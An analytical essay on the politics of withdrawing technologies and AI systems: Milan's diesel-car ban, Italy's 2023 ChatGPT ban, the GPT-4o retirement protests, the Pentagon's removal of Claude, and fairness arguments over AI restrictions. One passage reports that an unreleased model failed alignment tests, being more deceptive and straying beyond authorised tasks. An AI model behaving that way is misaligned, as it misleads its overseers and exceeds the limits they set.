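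*The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) studied how the owners of banned cars reacted. In January 2021, YouGov surveyed 1,073 car owners who lived in the zone. European Union emission standards run from Euro 1 to Euro 6, and higher numbers are cleaner. The study compared 293 people who had owned a Euro 4 diesel car when Sala announced the ban with 412 owners of similar cars that the city did not ban (petrol Euro 4, petrol Euro 5 and diesel Euro 5). The survey also included 303 owners of Euro 6 cars, as a check on the method, and 65 people who did not know their car's class.

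The median owner of a banned car estimated a loss of €2,500 to €5,000. The midpoint of that range, €3,750, is about 17% of the median resident's gross annual income. Fewer than 10% of owners reported no loss.

Italy voted for the European Parliament in May 2019, and Colantone and colleagues estimate that owning a banned car raised a person's chance of choosing Lega by 13.5 percentage points. This is a large effect, given that Lega's support in the whole sample was 24.4%. The ban did not apply to Euro 4 diesels until October 2019, so these owners were reacting largely to a loss they expected.

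The owners had not turned against environmental policy. They were as likely as other drivers to take short showers and to want Italy to become climate neutral by 2050. They expressed more interest in donating to a local clean-air group and in paying to plant a tree, although only one survey respondent bought a tree through the link provided. They were also 36 points more likely to say that governments and big firms, more than citizens, were responsible for protecting the environment. The researchers conclude that the owners objected to paying so much of the cost themselves.

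### What the 13.5 points measure

The headline figure is not the plain difference between owners of banned cars and other drivers. Diesel drivers may vote differently from petrol drivers whatever the city does, and owners of older cars may vote differently from owners of newer ones. To separate these differences from the effect of the ban, the researchers used an equation of this form:

chance of voting Lega = α + β × diesel + γ × Euro 4 + δ × (diesel × Euro 4) + controls

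"Diesel" and "Euro 4" are each 1 for owners of such cars and 0 for everyone else. Their product, the interaction term, is 1 only for owners of banned cars, so δ is supposed to capture the effect of the ban. The version without controls gives these differences in Lega's support, in percentage points, compared with owners of petrol Euro 5 cars:

| | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 0 | −9.3 |
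| Euro 4 | −4.8 | −2.2 (banned) |

Diesel drivers were 9.3 points less likely than petrol drivers to vote for Lega among Euro 5 owners, but 2.6 points more likely among Euro 4 owners. The difference between these two gaps, δ, is 11.9 points. The method assumes that without the ban, Euro 4 diesel drivers would also have been 9.3 points less likely than Euro 4 petrol drivers to vote for Lega.

The table also shows that owners of banned cars were only about 2 points more likely to vote for Lega than drivers in the three comparison groups combined. This is the main criticism in a replication note by comradeS (2026), *What the Eighteen-Point Green Backlash Measures*. Without controls, the difference could easily be chance. With controls for age, gender, education and income, the difference is 8 points and the interaction term is 18.3. comradeS is an AI agent, and submitted the note to the Agentic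 Journal of Political Science, where AI agents write the papers, review them and make the editorial decisions. The note was still with the editor when the journal listed it, but its calculations agree with the original paper's table.

The controls matter because the owners of banned cars were richer and better educated than the comparison groups. About 39% of them had an income above €70,000, compared with 6% to 20% in the comparison groups. Using these characteristics, Colantone and colleagues predicted that only 16.8% of the owners would support Lega, against 23.8% of the comparison group. Roughly equal support for Lega in the two groups would therefore suggest that something had pushed the owners of banned cars towards it.

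The researchers also asked how people had voted before the ban, and taking this into account removes most of the disagreement:

| Adjusted for | Interaction term (points) | Plain difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9 | about 2 |
| Age, gender, education and income | 18.3 | about 8 |
| The same, plus vote in the 2018 national election | 11.5 | about 10 |
| The same, plus vote in the 2018 regional election | 9.4 | about 11 |
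| The same, plus vote in the 2016 city election | 14.6 | about 13 |

The plain differences in the last three rows are approximate because they combine the published coefficients with the sizes of the groups in the survey. The headline 13.5 is the average of the five interaction terms shown here and a sixth, 15.4, which includes people who didn't know their car's class. Accounting for earlier votes nearly eliminates the difference between diesel and petrol drivers of Euro 5 cars, so most of that difference seems to have existed before the ban, as the method assumed.

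A shift of around 10 points fits this evidence better than either 2 or 18, but the figure is still very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 18.3-point estimate runs from about 3 to 34, and respondents had to remember in 2021 how they had voted as far back as 2016. *A Comment on "The Political Consequences of Green Policies"* (Caro, Labovich and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the main results and tried other methods, which generally confirmed the conclusions but gave smaller effects.

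Two further checks support the idea that the ban caused the shift. In the same kind of comparison, owners of diesel Euro 5 cars, which the city had not banned, were no more likely to favour Lega than owners of petrol Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars. Owners of banned cars also had not been moving towards Lega between 2016 and 2018. Colantone and colleagues later corrected the error bars in four of their charts, which did not change the results.

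### Owners who received compensation

The city offered owners of banned vehicles money towards a replacement car, a motorcycle, a bicycle or a public transport pass. Those who received it were no more likely to vote for Lega than drivers whose cars were not banned. Owning a banned car raised the chance of voting for Lega by an estimated 20.7 percentage points, and receiving compensation lowered it by an estimated 25.4.

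The dates make it doubtful that the money reduced the opposition. Applications opened in April 2019, a month before the election, and only for people on low incomes. The city did not open the scheme to everyone until July 2020, too late for those payments to affect the vote in May 2019. The survey recorded only whether people had received money by January 2021, so it does not show who had been paid before the election. Some owners may have voted expecting compensation, since there was public pressure to widen the scheme, but the city had not announced that it would.

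Owners also had to apply for compensation, and those who trusted the city government may have been more willing to apply and less inclined to vote for Lega in the first place. Colantone and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say only that the result is consistent with compensation reducing opposition. The payments were substantial, averaging €2,328 in 2019 and €3,557 in 2020, close to the median loss.

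### Whether the officials gave way

The owners noticed their loss, blamed the ban and had a party to organise them. They also easily avoided Olson's problem, because people who were going to vote anyway could use their vote to oppose the policy with no extra effort. Yet the city still banned Euro 4 diesels four months after the election, and Sala won a second term in 2021.

Part of the reason is that the ban could have moved only a small number of votes. Milan had about 684,000 registered vehicles, of which 34,302 were Euro 4 diesels. Even if each had a different owner who voted, a 13.5-point shift would have given Lega only about 4,600 more votes. Few of those would have come from Sala's supporters. Only 3% of those who switched to Lega had previously voted for the Democratic Party, while about half came from small parties. The researchers found no clear fall in the Democratic Party's support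 among owners of banned cars.

Officials elsewhere have faced more serious opposition than those in Milan. Colantone and colleagues cite a study by the political scientist Leah Stokes, which found that the governing party's vote share in Ontario fell by 4% to 10% in precincts with an existing or planned wind turbine. In France, a carbon tax increase in 2018 affected motorists across the country. The "Yellow Vests" demonstrated and blocked roads, and the government abandoned the increase. Withdrawing an AI system that only one profession uses would probably produce opposition on Milan's scale, unless that profession could stop something as important as traffic.

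## What happened when AI already in use was withdrawn

Since 2023, an Italian regulator, a technology company and a defence ministry have each taken an AI system away from people who were using it. Only the regulator imposed a safety restriction in the sense used here, and it did so to protect privacy. The other two cases help show how users react when they lose a system, and whether those who removed it reverse their decision.

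| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Data protection authority | OpenAI | OpenAI | The president and the defence secretary |
| Reason | Privacy law | A newer model replaced it | OpenAI retired the model | Dispute over limits on military use |
| Notice | None | Little or none | About two weeks | Six months |
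| Who lost it | Users in Italy | Most ChatGPT users | Those still using the model | Military staff and contractors |
| What they did | Complained and evaded the block | Protested online | Protested online in larger numbers | Complained anonymously and delayed |
| Did it hold? | For four weeks, until OpenAI addressed the privacy concerns | No, OpenAI reversed it within days | Yes | Yes, but it finished a month or two late |

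### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, which had been public for four months. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing huge amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns.

The ban came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could treat it as an experiment. Three studies used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub publicly records the time of every edit. Each study compared how activity changed among users in Italy and in nearby countries, so anything that affected all the countries equally should cancel out.

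Kreitmeir and Raschky completed the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, the finished versions of programs that developers publish for download, and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, about 2.4% of these developers published a release. The ban lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or half, so on a given day it stopped only about one developer in eighty from publishing a release. The margin of error is wide, and the reduction could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to nine tenths. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes,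 showed no significant fall, and developers who listed no organisation showed no significant fall on any measure.

The same study found a rise in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers probably lost time finding a way around the block. If so, the two bad days resulted largely from efforts to evade the ban, and would be weak evidence of how well people could work without ChatGPT.

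### Why the later studies disagree about novices

The same two economists soon replaced their study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output. Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", meaning a reported bug or request, on a given day. But less experienced users became more productive. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day, normally about 23%, rose by about two percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days into the working week and then shrank.

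Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They followed 88,022 users for sixteen weeks and estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 10%. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2%, while that of more experienced users did not change significantly.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second study | Bonabi and colleagues |
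|---|---|---|
| Who counts as inexperienced | Accounts created in 2017 or later, about half of users | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Main measure | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions each week |
| Period | Four working days before and four after the ban began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
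| Result for inexperienced users | About 8% more likely to be productive on a given day | 15.2% fewer contributions |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to time. Software development goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days may be too short to see the damage. But time cannot fully explain the disagreement, because in their own weekly estimates for all users, the biggest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days the other study examined.

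How each study defines a novice probably matters more. An account created in early 2017 was six years old when the ban began, so the second study's "less experienced" group includes people who had been programming for years. If real beginners could barely work without ChatGPT, but people with three or four years' experience worked better without its mistakes, the newest quarter of accounts would show a fall while the newest half could show a rise.

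Different measures of productivity could also lead to different results. A programmer who works on four days instead of three, but uploads ten changes instead of fifteen, looks more productive by days worked and less productive by number of changes. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they repeated their analysis with counts, so the choice of measure is unlikely to account for all of the difference.

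Each result has a plausible explanation. Beginners may lose the most from a ban because they have the least knowledge to fall back on. But the ban may also have spared them mistakes, because ChatGPT in 2023 made many programming errors that beginners could not spot. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Later models are much better at programming, so a similar ban today would probably hurt beginners more and spare them fewer mistakes.

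Researchers even disagree about what else Italians could use. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues found that neither had yet launched in Europe. They agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, kept working. If many developers had switched to it, the ban should have hurt productivity less in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects using only those languages and by 8.5% in projects using only others, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

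None of these figures measures dependence, because none of the studies compares output during the ban with output before ChatGPT. The 6.4% could consist entirely of benefits gained over the previous four months. The best hint of a more lasting effect is that novices, as Bonabi and colleagues write, had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. However, they also report that no group's productivity was then significantly different from its level before the ban.

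The political lesson is also limited, because people who could get round the ban in ten minutes had little reason to campaign against it. Italian developers did complain online, and some worried about falling behind foreign competitors. But the authority lifted the ban after OpenAI addressed its privacy concerns, rather than in response to pressure from users.

### GPT-4o: a reversal, then a retirement

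On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Protests began within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X. Within days OpenAI gave way and brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model. It later explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

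Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was a product upgrade, though it had some connection to safety. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. The company also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Some users who asked for GPT-4o back may therefore have wanted qualities that OpenAI considered faults.

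*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and recorded whether the writer had built GPT-4o into their work, was attached to it as a companion, or both.

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work dependence only | 99 | 6.7% |
| Attachment only | 309 | 20.9% |
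| Both | 93 | 6.3% |
| Neither | 981 | 66.2% |

About 13% of posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% expressed attachment to it. One creative professional called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business", while others mourned it as a friend, in some cases by name.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. A few very attached people could have raised the share of posts about attachment by posting dozens of times. The percentages are therefore shares of posts under one hashtag, and shouldn't be read as shares of protesters, let alone of ChatGPT's users.

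Lai also tested whether losing a choice changed the kind of protest. In 72 posts, users explicitly said that OpenAI had taken away their choice or forced the change on them. About 31% of these posts also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive words, such as "forced", the figure was 52%, or 16 posts. Complaints about losing a choice had no clear link with expressions of grief. The results fit the idea that people resist more when someone visibly takes a freedom away. But complaints about being forced are already close to the language of rights, so some of the link between the two may just reflect how people talk.

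OpenAI tried again in 2026. It announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Larger protests therefore had less effect, which counts against the simple idea that decision-makers back down when enough people object. There are several possible reasons, and the evidence can't separate them. Users had had six more months to switch models, plus the two weeks' formal notice. OpenAI may also have learned from the first protest roughly how many customers it would lose. And 6,270 accounts is very few compared with ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI had already put at about 100 million people a week in late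 2023.

The larger study also suggests that attachment was more important than work. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, of which 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each of these could have up to two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
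| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of collaboration | 11% |

Practical help with work or study falls mostly into the last row, and 63% of the posts in that row also mentioned trust or a relationship. The 28% who saw no equivalent alternative may include people whose work suffered, but others probably missed a companion.

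Both studies covered only people who used a hashtag calling for GPT-4o to stay. They leave out users who were indifferent or preferred GPT-5, and those who relied on GPT-4o at work but adapted by rewriting their prompts. An accountant whose reports now need an extra hour of checking is less likely to post about it than someone who has lost a confidant. More people may therefore have depended on GPT-4o than protested its withdrawal.

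Even so, the best-documented protest against the loss of an AI system, GPT-4o, came largely from people who missed its company or its manner. They got the model back the first time it was withdrawn. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving for another supplier, and "voice", staying to demand a change. People who believed that a particular companion existed only in GPT-4o had no other supplier to leave for. In Wu's sample, only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

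### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon withdrew Anthropic's Claude, which was part of military operations, against the wishes of many of the people using it. Claude had been the first AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff used it to summarise intelligence and write software. It was also built into Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps to select targets.

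The withdrawal arose from a contract dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted them available for "all lawful purposes". *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

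The government removed Claude because its supplier insisted on limits, and turned to other suppliers that would accept the government's terms. This was not a safety restriction, because the government was not responding to harm that Claude had caused or was likely to cause. The case is still a useful test of how hard it is to remove an AI system once an organisation has built its work around it.

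The military had six months to phase Claude out. A source close to Palantir described swapping models as "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the work surrounding the swap was slower. Security officials had to approve each replacement, and software changes at the Pentagon are so slow that installing Microsoft Office can take months, according to Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official. Staff also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

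Air Force Times described the first weeks of the withdrawal in March. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, along with the AI agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because people had used Claude Code to create many of its workflows. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

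Staff did not openly defy the order. One official said they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". But some were "slow-rolling" the change, in the words of a Pentagon technologist, because they were still using Claude to automate their tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Delay was reasonable if the order might be reversed, because an agency that had already switched would then have to switch back.

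Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that by September about 90% of the classified work, including all the work on Maven, had moved to other models. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report from 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August, but removing Claude took a month or two longer because it was built into several systems.

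The whole removal therefore took a little over seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. But that estimate was for certifying an individual system, and the Pentagon fast-tracked its migration. The Pentagon also had other suppliers willing to replace the withdrawn AI. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks, and the Pentagon has since worked with Google and xAI.

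Senior figures later played down the effect of withdrawing Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had already been replaced with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Both men have reasons to say so, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed the difference on the limits of the government's platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email. No published figures compare the military's output before, during and after its use of Claude.

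The users' frustration delayed the Pentagon's removal of Claude, but nothing stopped it. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation made under a different law, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials within the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic.

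This case complicates the idea of institutional business power, which firms gain when the state comes to rely on them. Anthropic had users inside the government who valued its product and warned against losing it, but they answered to the people who had ordered the removal. Their reliance gave them a reason to delay the removal and, for a while, the means to do so, but they could not veto it. Michael drew a different lesson, saying that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon's first priority was now to have several.

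### A model that never reached the public

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at an earlier stage, before its release. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

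These safety concerns are more serious than any OpenAI gave for replacing GPT-4o, but the decision took nothing from ChatGPT's users because GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The contrast fits the argument about dependence, but it is only one case, and the two decisions differed in other ways. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety, a reason customers may accept more readily than a product upgrade. It also did so voluntarily and could have reversed the decision. A government that blocked a finished model against its developer's wishes would still face a company that had spent heavily on training it, even if no users objected.

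### Decisions that no legislature made

Elected representatives did not vote on a new restriction in any of these cases. Italy's authority enforced existing privacy law. OpenAI changed its own product and could reverse the change in a few days. The Pentagon was a customer changing suppliers, and its staff had to follow orders. To ban a class of AI systems, a legislature would need to form a majority and keep it while companies lobbied, users wrote letters and members thought about the next election.

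That might make a law harder to pass than any of these decisions were to make, but it could also make the law easier for users to adapt to. Legislators can include a long notice period, exemptions or payments, none of which Italian users received in 2023. People who rely on the AI can also use the delays to prepare, although opponents can use them to organise.

Each withdrawal also left users with a substitute: GPT-5 for those who lost GPT-4o, Copilot for Italian programmers, and Claude's competitors for the Pentagon. A law against a whole class of systems would therefore probably cause greater losses and more opposition than these withdrawals did.

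These cases include only withdrawals that somebody attempted. If dependence is a powerful obstacle, its main effect may be to stop officials from proposing restrictions at all. For example, if a health minister dropped a plan to suspend a diagnostic system after hospital directors objected privately, there would be no ban or public reaction to study.

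## How a safety restriction becomes a dispute about fairness

Hospital directors who want a health minister to drop a plan to suspend a diagnostic system can point to the delays and the cost. But every rule burdens someone, and the minister can reply that safety is worth it. The directors have a better chance if they can show that the suspension is unfair, for example because a richer hospital nearby can afford extra radiologists and they can't. That argument may persuade people who have never used the system.

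A fairness claim is an argument that a restriction distributes losses or access unjustly. Four of them are common in disputes about AI:

- **Hardship:** the loss falls on those least able to bear it.
- **Compliance:** large firms can meet the requirements and small ones cannot.
- **Exclusion:** the restriction shuts latecomers out of gains that others already have.
- **Planning:** people arranged their lives or businesses around what the law allowed.

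An official who does not separate these claims may choose the wrong remedy, such as giving a permanent exemption to a firm that only needed more time.

### Losses that fall on people with few alternatives

The hardship claim has three premises: a restriction takes something from a group, that group is poorer than others or has fewer substitutes, and a different rule could achieve similar safety while taking less from it. Objectors often leave out the third premise, but without it they have shown only that the group deserves help.

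Blind users of Be My Eyes, an app that describes their surroundings, had a claim of this kind in 2023, when the app was testing a feature that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs. That July, The New York Times reported that the feature had stopped describing people's faces, for privacy reasons. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model, acknowledged that blind people wanted to know what they and others looked like. By then, 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing the feature.

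Sighted users lost little, because they could look at the photograph. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also gives the complaint some support, since it commits governments to promoting disabled people's access to new information technologies.

However, the people in the photographs had not agreed to let an AI comment on their faces, and it might have misjudged their age, race or mood. Someone who would struggle to bear a loss may still have no right to avoid it by harming a stranger. Often the answer is to keep the rule and help the people it hurts, as Milan did when it paid some owners of banned cars. But for blind users, money is a poor substitute for knowing what their own children look like, so a narrower restriction would have helped them more. OpenAI said it hoped eventually to let blind users identify people while dealing with the risks to privacy and of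 bias.

### Requirements that small firms cannot afford

Many compliance costs are fixed. A $100,000 audit costs a firm with $1 million in sales 10% of its revenue, but a firm with $10 billion in sales only 0.001%. To argue that this is unfair, the small firm also has to show that it creates too little danger to justify the expense.

Tomkowitz (2026) made this kind of argument for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, in testimony on ten AI proposals before the New York City Council. One proposal would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them. Tomkowitz objected that several of the bills define AI so broadly that they could cover routine customer service software, and pointed out that firms cannot estimate the cost of meeting standards the city has not yet written. The Chamber did not oppose all regulation, but asked the council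 to concentrate on clearly defined high-risk uses.

Legislators can often answer the compliance claim while keeping the restriction, by exempting small firms or regulating only the developer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller AI companies that do not work at the frontier. Most small firms buy AI rather than build it, so a duty on developers gives these firms no extra paperwork, although it may raise the prices they pay.

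But a company's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are. A three-person company could release a model that helps people make a biological weapon, and the victims would be harmed just as much as if a large company had released it.

### Would a slowdown entrench the largest companies?

A similar dispute broke out over AI development itself after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay, published on 12 September, proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, agreeing on common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

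Critics thought the plan would protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Konwinski (2026) had already warned in July, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, that safety was becoming a reason to let a few private companies decide who could work at the frontier. Amodei's essay gave these critics some support by promising developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

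Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on its design. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on an ability scale and a smaller rival's scores 80. Without restrictions, each would gain 40 points over the next year.

| Rule for the year | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| No model may exceed 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Every model may gain at most 10 | 110 | 90 | 20 |
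| Models may improve at a rate of only 10 a year once they reach 100 | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Only the leader can get a licence to train | 140 | 80 | 60 |

A licence that only the leader could obtain would shut the rival out, while a freeze at the frontier would let it catch up. Even with an equally good model, the rival might struggle to win customers, because clinics that had built their work around the leader's product might stay to avoid the cost of switching.

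Amodei's September essay states that pacing does not mean halting training, and he wrote in November that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. His critics did not want unrestricted AI. Karpf wanted the government to enforce the rules, and compared evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposed a well-funded research commons as a counterweight to the companies. The critics' complaint is about who sets the limits, so a strong public regulator would answer much of it.

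Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

These subscribers would keep the models they already had, but they say they would lose the improvement that competition would have brought. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety. Their complaint is therefore compatible with a slowdown that Congress imposes.

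The companies may struggle to defend a private agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. But the subscribers first have to prove that an agreement exists, and several executives publicly praising the same essay may not amount to one. An exemption from Congress could remove the legal risk, but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

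These disputes give little support to the argument from dependence. The critics worried about concentrated power, and the subscribers worried about competition. President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" (Dunham, 2026, *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*). None of them objected that a slowdown would leave workers unable to do their jobs.

Dunham also interviewed Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, who thinks employers face a prisoner's dilemma. None of them wants to freeze its use of AI while competitors continue, and only the government can regulate them all at once. An employer in that position might find a common limit fairer than no limit.

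### Latecomers and poorer countries

The exclusion claim requires that early users gained something valuable, that the restriction stops latecomers from gaining it the same way, and that latecomers had no fair chance to do so sooner. Limits on who may buy chips or use a finished model fit these conditions better than a ban on training new models, which fits them poorly if everyone can still use the existing ones.

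In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, while leaving 18 close allies largely free to buy them. Its aims included keeping advanced AI away from hostile governments. The European Commission expressed concern because some EU members were not among the 18. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, arguing among other reasons that it had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Chip makers had also lobbied against the rule, so it is unclear how much the complaint about unequal treatment contributed to the decision.

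Poorer countries have made a broader claim to access. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling for closing the gaps in AI between and within countries and for helping developing countries benefit from the technology. It also called on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, so it supports wider access to AI but not a right to dangerous AI.

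Equal treatment does not require giving everyone access. If a system is too dangerous for Kenya to adopt, the government could withdraw it from the United States too. Latecomers also have less to lose, because staff at a clinic that never adopted the system have not lost skills by relying on it. Regulators are in a weaker position if they let existing users keep the system, because they would have to explain why it is safe enough for a clinic in Boston but too dangerous for one in Nairobi.

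### Who speaks for small firms

Small firms rarely have time to lobby, so other organisations make fairness claims on their behalf. The Connected Commerce Council's *AI at Work* campaign reports that 53% of small businesses have adopted AI tools, and that among those, 82% report revenue gains and 62% save at least 40 hours a month. The council wants a national framework to override state AI laws, which it describes as a costly patchwork for firms without legal teams.

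CNBC reported in March 2022 that Google and Amazon funded the council, and that several businesses on its membership list had never heard of it. The campaign's web page does not name its funders. One business it features, Sarah Wells Bags, uses Google's Gemini, Amazon's AI and a bookkeeping product.

A bag maker and an AI company such as Google might both prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules. But if a state law made AI suppliers responsible for costly errors, a federal law overriding it could help Google at the bag maker's expense.

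The council's web page omits details needed to assess its figures: who paid for the survey, how it found respondents, how it defined a small business, and what it counted as adopting AI. It directs readers to a separate playbook for the research. The council's 53% figure is more than double the share of very small firms that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Some of the gap might come from firms that had adopted AI but not used it in those two weeks. If the survey recruited respondents online, it might also have overrepresented AI users.

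The claimed saving of 40 hours a month is also high. The GenAI Adoption Tracker's figures imply that each person who uses generative AI at work saves about two hours a week, or a little over eight hours a month. A firm would need about five such users to save 40 hours, and many small businesses do not have five employees. The council's respondents may have been unusually heavy users, or they may have overestimated their savings.

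In the Chamber of Commerce's testimony, Tomkowitz cites the Chamber's own report to say that a majority of New York's small businesses are concerned about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. This concern is not evidence that a particular law has hurt anyone, and a business owner could have it without having read any of the laws.

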